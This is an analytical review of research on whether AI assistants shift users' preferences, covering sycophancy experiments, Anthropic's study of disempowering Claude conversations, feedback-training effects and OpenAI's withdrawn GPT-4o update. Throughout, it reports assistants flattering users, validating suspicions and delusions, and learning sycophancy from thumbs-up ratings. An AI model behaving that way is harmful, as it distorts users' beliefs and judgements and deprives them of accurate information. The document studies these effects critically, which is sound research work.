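Among participants, 76.0% used language models more often than before and 4.0% less often. Their preferences seemed to have changed much less. The researchers showed each person the statement they had written in 2023 and asked whether it still represented their preferences. Of the 530 people asked, 488 (92.0%) agreed or strongly agreed that it did.

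Participants could then edit the statement to reflect their current views, and 248 of them (46.8%) did. A language model picked out the topics in the old and new versions, and the researchers grouped the topics into 20 clusters, such as honesty, politeness and freedom from bias. Only the personalised guidance cluster became significantly more common, with the share of people asking for such guidance rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

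If these results are right, people can go from rarely using AI to using it every day without much change in how they say it should behave. That would be evidence against large and widespread shifts in stated preferences. But the result depends heavily on how the researchers asked about these preferences.

### Does seeing the old answer inflate agreement?

Seeing their own earlier statements probably makes people more likely to agree with them, though this study doesn't show by how much. Someone who sees her own words from two years ago has a reason to stand by them, because disagreeing would mean admitting that she had changed her mind or expressed herself badly. Agreeing also takes less effort than thinking the question through again. People in Wu's choice-blindness experiment usually accepted choices they had not made, so a person's acceptance of a statement as her own view is weak evidence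 that she would have written it today.

The edits suggest that participants agreed rather easily. Since 488 people endorsed their statement and 248 edited it, at least 206 did both. Some may only have corrected a spelling mistake, but others softened a rule, made it depend on the situation or replaced it.

Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small. Among people who made any, the average was 121 single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions. That is roughly 20 words, or about a sentence, in statements that were supposed to be two to five sentences long. Character counts are also a poor measure of how much someone's view has changed, because inserting "not" takes four keystrokes and reverses an instruction, while rewriting a whole sentence may leave its meaning intact.

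The editing task could also have hidden change, because participants started from their old answers and may have left them alone if they seemed good enough. Starting from a blank page would have required them to decide what mattered to them now. More than half of the participants left their 2023 statements unchanged in 2025.

The study itself could have caused the rise in requests for personalised guidance. Participants saw their old statements only at the end of a session that lasted 52 minutes on average, during which they had repeatedly judged which AI models seemed personalised to them. This might well have led some of them to add a line about personalisation. The rise amounts to about 40 people, so it would not take many such additions to produce it.

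In a better test, a randomly chosen half of the participants would write a new statement before seeing the old one and before talking to any model. Independent judges could then compare the two statements without knowing which came first. If the new statements matched the old ones about as well as two statements written a week apart, the case for stability would be much stronger.

Even then, people might state the same principle but change what they reward. A user could ask for honesty in both years and still, after two years of agreeable chatbots, mistake flattery for honesty more often. To detect this, researchers would need to have her rate the same replies again. Kirk and colleagues only wanted to know whether the 2023 statements were current enough to use in personalising a model, and the 92% is reasonable evidence that they were.

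The participants who returned may also differ from the roughly 970 who did not. They were somewhat older, and people who had lost interest in AI had less reason to return. Non-users could not serve as a comparison group either, because by 2025 only about 11 of the 530 who returned had never used a language model.

### What a model learned from their ratings

Most of the PRISM-X session tested whether training on the 2023 ratings produced a model that people liked better. The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it by direct preference optimisation. This method skips the separate reward model of ordinary RLHF and defines an answer's reward by how much more likely the model has become to produce it:

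r(a) = β × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the original model gives answer a, π(a) is the probability that the model in training gives it, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may depart from the original. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the model to the raters' choices.

One version of the model learned from everyone's ratings together. Another also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant, to capture individual tastes. A third did not have this training but received written information about the participant in its instructions. Participants talked to all three and the original model side by side, without knowing which was which.

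| Model | Chosen for best first reply | Average rating out of 100, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with individual tastes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everybody's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Given written information about the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on ratings worked, and learning individual tastes added only a little. The training also made the replies longer. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the trained models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher on specificity (how concrete and tailored a reply was).

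Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of each trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Each extra point of specificity went with ratings 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.2 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. If we multiply these figures by the changes that training caused, specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of the trained models' advantage, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. This breakdown is rough because the researchers did not vary the traits at random, and sycophantic replies may have had other attractive qualities.

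So raters valued useful detail more than flattery, but training on their ratings increased both. This is direct evidence that people's ratings can make a model more sycophantic, but not that AI had given people a taste for sycophancy. The ratings came from 2023, when about one in five of the people who later returned had never used a language model and only one in 20 used one daily. If recent feedback data shows a liking for agreeable answers, people may therefore have had it before they used AI.

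Kirk and colleagues also applied a cross-lagged model to individual turns of conversation. When a model was one point more sycophantic in one turn, the user was 0.057 points more sycophantic in the next, for instance by praising the assistant or seeking its approval. The link from user to model was stronger, at 0.151 points. The pattern was similar for relationship-seeking, at 0.074 points from model to user and 0.139 from user to model. The analysis allowed for constant differences between participants and between conversations, but not for events within a conversation. If a user mentions that her dog has died, both sides are likely to become warmer afterwards, even if neither is responding to the other's warmth. Users may also become more effusive during a conversation without any change in their preferences.

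### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Surveys may miss severe effects that happen to very few people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for these effects in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

They were interested in what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions go against those values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland (a distorted belief), or pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about (a distorted value judgement). It might also draft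 a public comment that doesn't reflect her position, which she submits because she is short of time (a distorted action).

The researchers usually could not see a user's values, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion, rating it as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential distortion | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
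| Value judgements | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to the AI |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

The first row mainly describes what the AI does, while the other two mainly describe what the user does. A high rating for value judgements therefore means that the user relied on Claude for moral verdicts, as she might have relied on any adviser, not that Claude pushed her towards a view she did not hold.

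Of the three categories, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common at the severe level, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rate for each of the other two was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

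Claude distorted beliefs most often by enthusiastically agreeing with something the user already suspected, such as that her relatives were spying on her, and rarely by inventing facts. The user then built on Claude's answer. In the typical case for value judgements, a user asked whether she was in the wrong and Claude gave a firm verdict on her partner's character. In the typical case for actions, a user asked what to text someone and appeared to send Claude's draft word for word.

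These rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. Over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Even a few mistakes matter when events are this rare. If the models wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

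### What users thought of these conversations

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs up more often than average.

Ratings followed a different pattern when there were signs that harm had occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more positive ratings than average, which makes sense if they did not know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted or made a value judgement against their own values. The researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

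These comparisons do not show that users preferred the distortion itself, because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues found the pattern in every subject area, so it does not arise merely because people give higher ratings when they discuss relationships than when they debug code.

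They also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among up to 32 candidate answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. It chose disempowering replies about as often as they appeared among the candidates. So the preference model did not show the apparent bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did little to reduce disempowering replies either.

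### Why a transcript cannot show changed values

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which distortion seemed to have actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users said they had sent a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it because it did not sound like them. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in the December sample.

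An assistant may have changed users' values even if transcripts don't show it. To establish that it changed someone's values, a researcher would need to know what those values were before and after the conversation, and what they would have been without it. A transcript may not contain any of this information. When a user asks Claude whether her husband is selfish and then agrees that he is, she may have reached that conclusion years ago and come for support, or she may be agreeing to end the discussion. Claude may also have persuaded her, though she may change her mind later that day.

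The researchers used regret as a sign of harm, but it is especially likely to miss a change in values. Someone whose values have changed will judge the conversation by her new values and may be glad it happened, as Bob was glad to have seen the conspiracy theories. Even if she later regrets it, she may never return to that conversation to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect their figures for actual distortion to be too low. Classification errors could instead make them too high, and a user who thanks Claude for opening her eyes may already have held the same belief.

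Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a person across months of use. A study that linked conversations to surveys, with users' consent, could compare what people valued before and after using an assistant, though it would still need a control group.

### Before and after a new model

The release of a new model can serve as a natural experiment, because users do not choose the date. Researchers plot an outcome over time, extend the earlier trend past the release, and check whether the later figures depart from it. A jump would suggest that the new model caused it, provided nothing else relevant happened at the same time and the data covered similar users before and after.

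In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the new models, partly because it unfolded over several months. A change caused only by the release should have appeared more abruptly.

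They considered whether people had simply started to discuss riskier subjects. Such subjects did become more common, but distortion potential also increased within them, so the mix of subjects cannot fully explain the increase. Users might have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, which would be the kind of change in users that this report examines. Or different people might have started leaving ratings.

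The increase could even have come from better models making fewer mistakes. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 40 have potential for distortion and 500 are complaints about basic errors. If a new model halves the number of errors and the complaints drop to 250, only 750 rated conversations remain. The same 40 conversations then rise from 4.0% of the total to 5.3%.

A company could separate these explanations by giving the new model to a randomly chosen half of its users a month before the rest. It would need to follow everyone in both halves, including people who leave no ratings, since the new model might change who leaves them.

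### Words that spread from AI

Chatbots' vocabulary seems to have spread into the wider culture. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes how researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Germany analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They found that people had begun to use more of the words that chatbots overuse. The article's examples include "delve", "realm" and "meticulous". The shift appeared even in niche areas such as religious podcasts.

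This evidence is about language, and a speaker who starts saying "delve" instead of "look into" has not shown that she wants anything different from AI or from life. She may have heard the word from a colleague or read out a script that an AI helped write, rather than picking it up by talking to a chatbot. Hiromu Yakura, one of the researchers, suggests that a shift in language can reshape thinking, but counting words can't test this. Researchers would also have to measure opinions or choices and check whether they changed among the people whose vocabulary did.

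The finding does matter for comparisons of users with non-users. If AI-favoured words can reach people who have never used ChatGPT, opinions about AI or expectations of how a sympathetic listener should talk might reach them too. Comparing users with non-users would then underestimate the assistant's total effect, because it would have indirectly influenced the non-users as well.

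## When users approve of the behaviour that changes them

Suppose the woman with the close friend quarrels with that friend over a forgotten birthday. She describes the quarrel to an assistant, which replies that she did nothing wrong. She becomes more certain that she was right, drops the apology she had half planned and gives the reply a thumbs up. The reply both changed her judgement and pleased her, so a company that looks only at her rating can't detect the change.

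Data from ordinary use gives some reason to expect users to approve of behaviour that changes them. Claude users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for distortion, and training on the PRISM ratings made a model more sycophantic. But neither study measured whether the replies people liked had also changed what they thought. To find out, researchers have to assign sycophantic replies at random, then ask people whether they liked the replies and what they now think.

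### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o's reply had supported them. Each participant read either that reply or a version that agreed with the forum.

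In the third experiment of their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The table gives the estimated difference the sycophantic version made on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
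|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies more highly and trusted it more. Their average rating of how likely they were to use it again was 13% higher than the other group's, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone did.

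Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. The messages had no real consequences, but writing one is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating is.

Changing the tone from machine-like to warm, or telling people that a human had written the reply, made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. People rated the same reply lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Ratings therefore do not show that an answer had little influence or that its influence was harmless.

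### Flattery or criticism?

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so we can't tell which of the two changed people's views. The reported percentages imply that, after the live chat, people rated how right they had been at about 5.2 with the sycophantic model and 4.2 with the disapproving one. The flattery caused the whole difference if people would have said 4.2 without any conversation, and none of it if they would have said 5.2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral group and explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

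Ibrahim and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid this problem. They compared a sycophantic AI with one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In two studies they added a third AI that challenged the user, to measure the effects of affirmation and challenge separately. Their three-week study found that users of a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world interactions.

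It is also unclear whose judgement the live chat distorted. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gave a rough standard of who was wrong. The participants' own conflicts had no such verdict, and the disapproving model had to call their behaviour unjustified whatever they had done. Some of the people who talked to it may have become willing to apologise for something that was not their fault.

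However, the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. When the researchers gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

### Firmer opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in politics. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. After a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that challenged people's beliefs had the opposite effect. Comparing overall averages would miss a shift towards more extreme views.

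People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and chose them over the disagreeable ones. They also came away rating themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased but the disagreeable ones highly biased.

Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. If that is right, an assistant could still entrench people's opinions after its developer removed all the praise. The developer could also keep the warm manner and have the assistant present both sides. Ratings would not reliably show whether an assistant was one-sided, because people would be rating its manner more than its selection of facts.

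*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. It reports that an ordinary model, though sycophantic by the paper's own measures, depolarised people's choices, bringing those who had leaned in opposite directions closer together. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, people's choices no longer differed significantly from the control group's.

The results may be compatible. An assistant can side with the user and still mention considerations she had not thought of, which may bring her closer to people who disagree with her. Extra sycophancy removed most of that benefit, the direction Rathje's results would predict. But it didn't leave people more polarised than if they had not used the assistant, so a model can score highly on tests of sycophancy without making its users more extreme.

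### Why a careful reasoner is misled

A user doesn't have to be vain or biased for one-sided evidence to mislead her. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

To update her belief in a hypothesis h after seeing evidence d, she multiplies her earlier probability for h by the probability of d if h is true, then rescales the results for all hypotheses so that they add up to 1. If the evidence comes from the real world, her beliefs move towards the truth as it accumulates. A sycophantic assistant instead supplies evidence that fits whatever hypothesis she has just told it.

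Suppose she has to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. She thinks two rules equally likely: "any three even numbers", which is correct, and "even numbers going up by two". For simplicity, suppose 100 sequences fit the first rule and 10 of those also fit the second. She tells the assistant that she suspects the second rule, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example.

That sequence has a probability of 1 in 100 under the broad rule and 1 in 10 under the narrow rule. The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule, so her confidence in it rises from 50% to 91%. A second example of the same kind raises it to 99%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the assistant picked the examples at random from all those that fit the true rule. If it had, nine out of ten examples would have broken her rule, and she would have needed only one of those to see that the rule was wrong.

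Now suppose that many people play, half of them guess each rule, and the assistant gives everyone an example that fits their guess. After one example, their average confidence in the true rule is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, this average doesn't change when people state hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think each one is. The group learns nothing, even though further examples make each person surer of her first guess.

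If she knew how the assistant chose its examples, she would realise that it would have shown her 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, and her confidence would stay at 50%. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a separate model in which an ideal reasoner is also vulnerable. There, the user brings a bolder version of her idea each time the chatbot agrees, so she can end up far from where she began.

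Batista and Griffiths tested their argument by having 557 people play three rounds of the same game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round, participants stated their guess at the rule and their confidence in it. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

| How the chatbot chose the next sequence | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list of even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
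| As it liked, with instructions to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no further instructions | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the chatbot without special instructions. That chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as the explicitly sycophantic versions did.

Contrary to one of the researchers' predictions, people whose examples fitted their guess did not find the rule significantly less often than people whose examples contradicted it. Instructing the chatbot to praise people also did not lower the discovery rate below that of people using the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that the examples caused the harm rather than the compliments. The ordinary chatbot may have produced a sequence such as 8-10-12 because it is an obvious way to continue 2-4-6, and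 not in order to agree with the player. The player would still be misled in the same way and would have no reason to give the chatbot a bad rating.

### Assistants that share the user's opinion

People may prefer an assistant that agrees with them even if it doesn't flatter them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 1,000 people in the UK for their views on a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. Each person then spent three to five minutes discussing it with a version of GPT-5 that argued for one side. The researchers chose the side at random, so chance determined whether the AI agreed with the person.

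Participants rated an AI that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying. The differences were moderate. For example, trust in the AI that argued for a position rose with the participant's own support for it (a correlation of 0.29), and trust in the AI that argued against the position fell as that support rose (−0.24). Matching the AI's personality to the participant's, as extroverted or introverted, had little effect, and introverts liked the introverted version less than extroverts did.

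People also considered the AI more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further towards its position when it disagreed. Eder and colleagues suggest that AI may be unusually persuasive when it opposes people, and that people are poor at judging whether an AI has influenced them.

Regression to the mean could explain part of this contrast, and it also complicated the two-week follow-up by Teng and colleagues. If someone first gives an unusually favourable answer and later a more moderate one, the change counts as movement towards an AI that argued against the topic and away from one that argued in favour. The opposing AI would therefore seem more persuasive even if neither had any effect. The average shift towards the assigned side, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, is more trustworthy because random assignment roughly cancels this error.

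Rathje and colleagues found that an AI's agreement moves people, while Eder and colleagues found that disagreement moves them more. These findings are compatible because the teams measured different things. Rathje and colleagues measured how far people ended up from the middle. Eder and colleagues measured movement towards the AI's position, and an AI that already agrees with people can't move them much closer. Both findings are awkward for a company that relies on ratings, because people approve of an assistant that confirms what they think and mark down one that might change their minds, even when it has the better argument.

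### Accuracy and approval

Both of those experiments compared agreement with opposition. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also included an ordinary assistant. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to be respectful but put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic.

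In a test where a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accurate version still gave the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. All four did about equally well on general-knowledge questions without such pressure, so the instructions had changed how the model responded to people rather than its knowledge.

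In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy topics with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The accurate version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one, and people also rated it less respectful and less trustworthy. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, so more sycophancy may stop increasing approval beyond a certain point. Similarly, in the UK trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, the appeal of a warmer assistant levelled off and then declined.

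Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. This figure counts changes in any direction, so it does not necessarily conflict with Rathje's findings. Opinions moved further from the middle in 19% of discussions with the accurate version and in 26% to 28% with the other three. That fits Rathje's result, although Naveed and Fain report these percentages only as a description, and groups of about 50 people are too small to detect a modest effect. People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the ordinary one.

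In a second experiment, 198 people received feedback on emails they had drafted, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours. People who used the accurate version of the assistant added more words when they revised than those who used the more agreeable one. However, an AI grader that was not told which version each person had used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The task may have been too easy for good criticism to make much difference.

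Naveed and Fain call their main result an accuracy–approval gap, but they caution that it does not show anyone preferring a wrong answer to a right one, because they measured accuracy and approval on different sets of tasks. Their instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree. Participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than being told they were wrong, in which case a more tactful assistant could close much of the gap.

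### Do users penalise sycophancy they notice?

People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and the ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations. This means the average rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot was higher than about 99% of the ratings of the others. But participants were answering a questionnaire about sycophancy, and the chatbots were designed to differ.

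Without such prompting, people often miss sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described the AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often when it was sycophantic as when it was not. Sycophancy affected people's judgement more when they believed their adviser was more objective. Rathje's participants noticed bias mainly in the chatbot that disagreed with them. If this is typical, users penalise bias mainly in assistants that disagree with them and often overlook it in sycophantic ones.

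*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected comments from people who had noticed sycophancy in ChatGPT. Some lost confidence in the assistant once they realised how readily it agreed, and some worried that constant validation would encourage people to cut off friends and relatives. Others defended the behaviour, including a mental health professional who had supported people with severe depression and described such affirmation as healing. People who write publicly about a chatbot's flattery are not typical users, so these comments show the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

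None of these studies isolates how noticing an assistant's sycophancy affects users' ratings. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same sycophantic assistant, tell a randomly chosen half how it had been instructed, and compare the ratings. They would also have to measure people's judgement, because in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues people rated the AI's advice lower but still followed it.

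### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes how it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. It began releasing the update to the public on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

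The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update minus the ratings signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

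User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried this update seemed to like it, and its scores on OpenAI's standard tests were generally good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

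An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits the UK trial, in which the initial appeal of warm models faded over the month. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help if users tire of flattery, but not if they remain pleased with an assistant that has persuaded them they are always right.

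The episode is good evidence that feedback can reward sycophancy, but not that users' preferences had changed. Consider a model trained on a total reward equal to the main signal plus w times the thumbs signal, where the company chooses w. Say a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.04 to 0.88. If w is 0.6, the flattering answer does, 1.24 to 1.12. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.6 would therefore teach the model to flatter even if every user's preferences stayed the same.

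OpenAI's account is consistent with that explanation. The company had added a new signal, the faulty version was public for only a few days, and the ratings used to train it predated its release. OpenAI would have needed repeat ratings of the same answers and a control group to show that what users reward had changed.

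## How changed preferences enter feedback data

If raters favour warm answers more this year than last, the assistant may have changed what they like. The same shift could also appear because people who dislike warmth stopped using the product, or because the raters saw an AI's verdict before giving their own. A developer who wants to correct the data has to know which of these happened, because each calls for a different remedy.

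### Rating a conversation that has just had an effect

A user who clicks thumbs up at the end of a conversation judges it by the beliefs she holds after it. The woman in the quarrel over the forgotten birthday might have dismissed the assistant's reply as flattery beforehand, but once the assistant has persuaded her that she was right, the same reply seems accurate to her. The reward r(a) is supposed to score answer a by a fixed standard, but here the answer has changed the beliefs she uses to judge it.

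This problem is milder when a user compares two answers, but the answer she reads first may still persuade her before she reads the other. Showing the answers in random order keeps either one from always having that advantage, though the more persuasive answer can still be chosen more often.

The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes close to testing this route, since people who talked to the sycophantic model became surer that they were right and also rated it higher. But agreement is pleasant, so they might have given those ratings even if their minds had not changed. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people to rate a pair of short replies to their own problem, randomly assign them to a sycophantic or a balanced conversation about it, and then ask them to rate the same pair again. If the sycophantic conversation raised the score of the more agreeable reply,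 it would have changed how people judge answers they had already seen.

### A reward that changes over time

To allow for change, we can give the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula a date:

P_t(a preferred to b) = σ(r_t(a) − r_t(b))

Here r_t(a) is the reward of answer a at time t, which can be a calendar date or how long a user has had the assistant. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, called the dynamic Bradley–Terry model.

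Pooling labels from different times averages the raters' choices, weighted by the number of labels from each time. Rewards fitted to those averages may not match anyone's preferences. Suppose new users love warm answers, long-term users love brisk ones, and both groups find a mixed style acceptable. The figures below are invented, and exaggerated to make the effect easy to see.

| Comparison | New users | Long-term users | Pooled equally |
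|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer warm to brisk | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Prefer mixed to warm | 31% | 96% | 64% |
| Prefer mixed to brisk | 96% | 31% | 64% |

The fitted model represents a user who cares little whether an answer is warm or brisk and mildly prefers a mixture. No user in this example has those preferences, and neither group ranks the mixed style first. A mixed style might still be a sensible compromise, but the developer would have chosen it without knowing that the two groups disagreed, and offering two styles might have been better.

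To account for changing preferences, Son and colleagues give older labels less weight. They multiply each label's contribution to the training penalty by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every time step that has passed. If γ is 0.9 and each step is a month, a label six months older than the newest counts for 53% as much, and one a year older for 28%. In their tests, this method worked better than ordinary training when preferences changed and no worse when they stayed the same. But they simulated the changes, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through labelling a dataset. The tests therefore show that the method can follow a shift, but not how often people's preferences shift like this.

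Discounting older labels also doesn't help when new and long-term users rate answers on the same day. And it assumes the latest preferences are the right ones to follow. If an assistant had changed those preferences, discounting would make the next model adopt the change sooner.

### First impressions and later ones

The best direct evidence that long-term users reward different things comes from the four-week UK trial by Kirk and colleagues. The warm models' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to 4 by session twenty. In the first session, people also found conversations on emotional topics 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates, but this gap narrowed by about 0.22 points per session. If it narrowed steadily, it would have reached zero around session thirteen.

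Suppose a developer can make one of two changes to a plain assistant. Making it warmer raises ratings by 11 points in a user's first session, but the gain falls steadily to 4 points in her twentieth. A hypothetical alternative, such as better-organised answers, raises ratings by 6 points in every session. A useful change could plausibly produce a steady gain, since the difference in helpfulness between warm and cool models did not change over the UK trial.

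| Data used | Gain from warmth | Gain from the rival | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sessions only | 11 | 6 | Warmth |
| All twenty sessions, equally | 7.5 | 6 | Warmth |
| Twentieth sessions only | 4 | 6 | Rival |

The rival style overtakes the warm style at session fifteen. If the developer mixes data from first and twentieth sessions, the warm style wins whenever first sessions supply more than about 29% (two-sevenths) of the ratings. The developer of a fast-growing product could therefore adopt the warm style even though 70% of the ratings came from people who would have preferred the rival. The choice could also reverse when growth slowed, even if users still responded to both styles in the same way.

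First-session data are partly right here. Someone who stopped using the assistant after twenty sessions would have been more satisfied, on average, with the warm version. If she continued and the gain from warmth stayed at 4 points from then on, her average satisfaction would drop below the rival's only after 35 sessions. The right choice depends on how long people keep using the assistant, which a rating doesn't record.

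### Dissatisfied users leave

Ratings come only from users who stay, so feedback data can shift when people leave, even if nobody's preferences change. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 600 consistently choose warm answers and 400 consistently choose brisk ones. The company makes its assistant warmer, and a tenth of the first group and half of the second leave. That leaves 540 users who choose warm answers and 200 who choose brisk ones. The share choosing warm answers has risen from 60% to 73%, and the fitted reward gap from about 0.41 to 0.99. To someone who saw only the totals, the assistant would seem to have made its users prefer warmer answers.

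In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspected that their data, which came from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT, was distorted by users leaving. Among light users, those who had more conversations also discussed a wider range of ideas. The researchers suggested that people who found ChatGPT unhelpful had probably stopped early, and that new users discover more uses over time. They did not conclude that using ChatGPT had broadened people's interests. Because they did not know how satisfied users were, their explanation is only an inference from who kept coming back.

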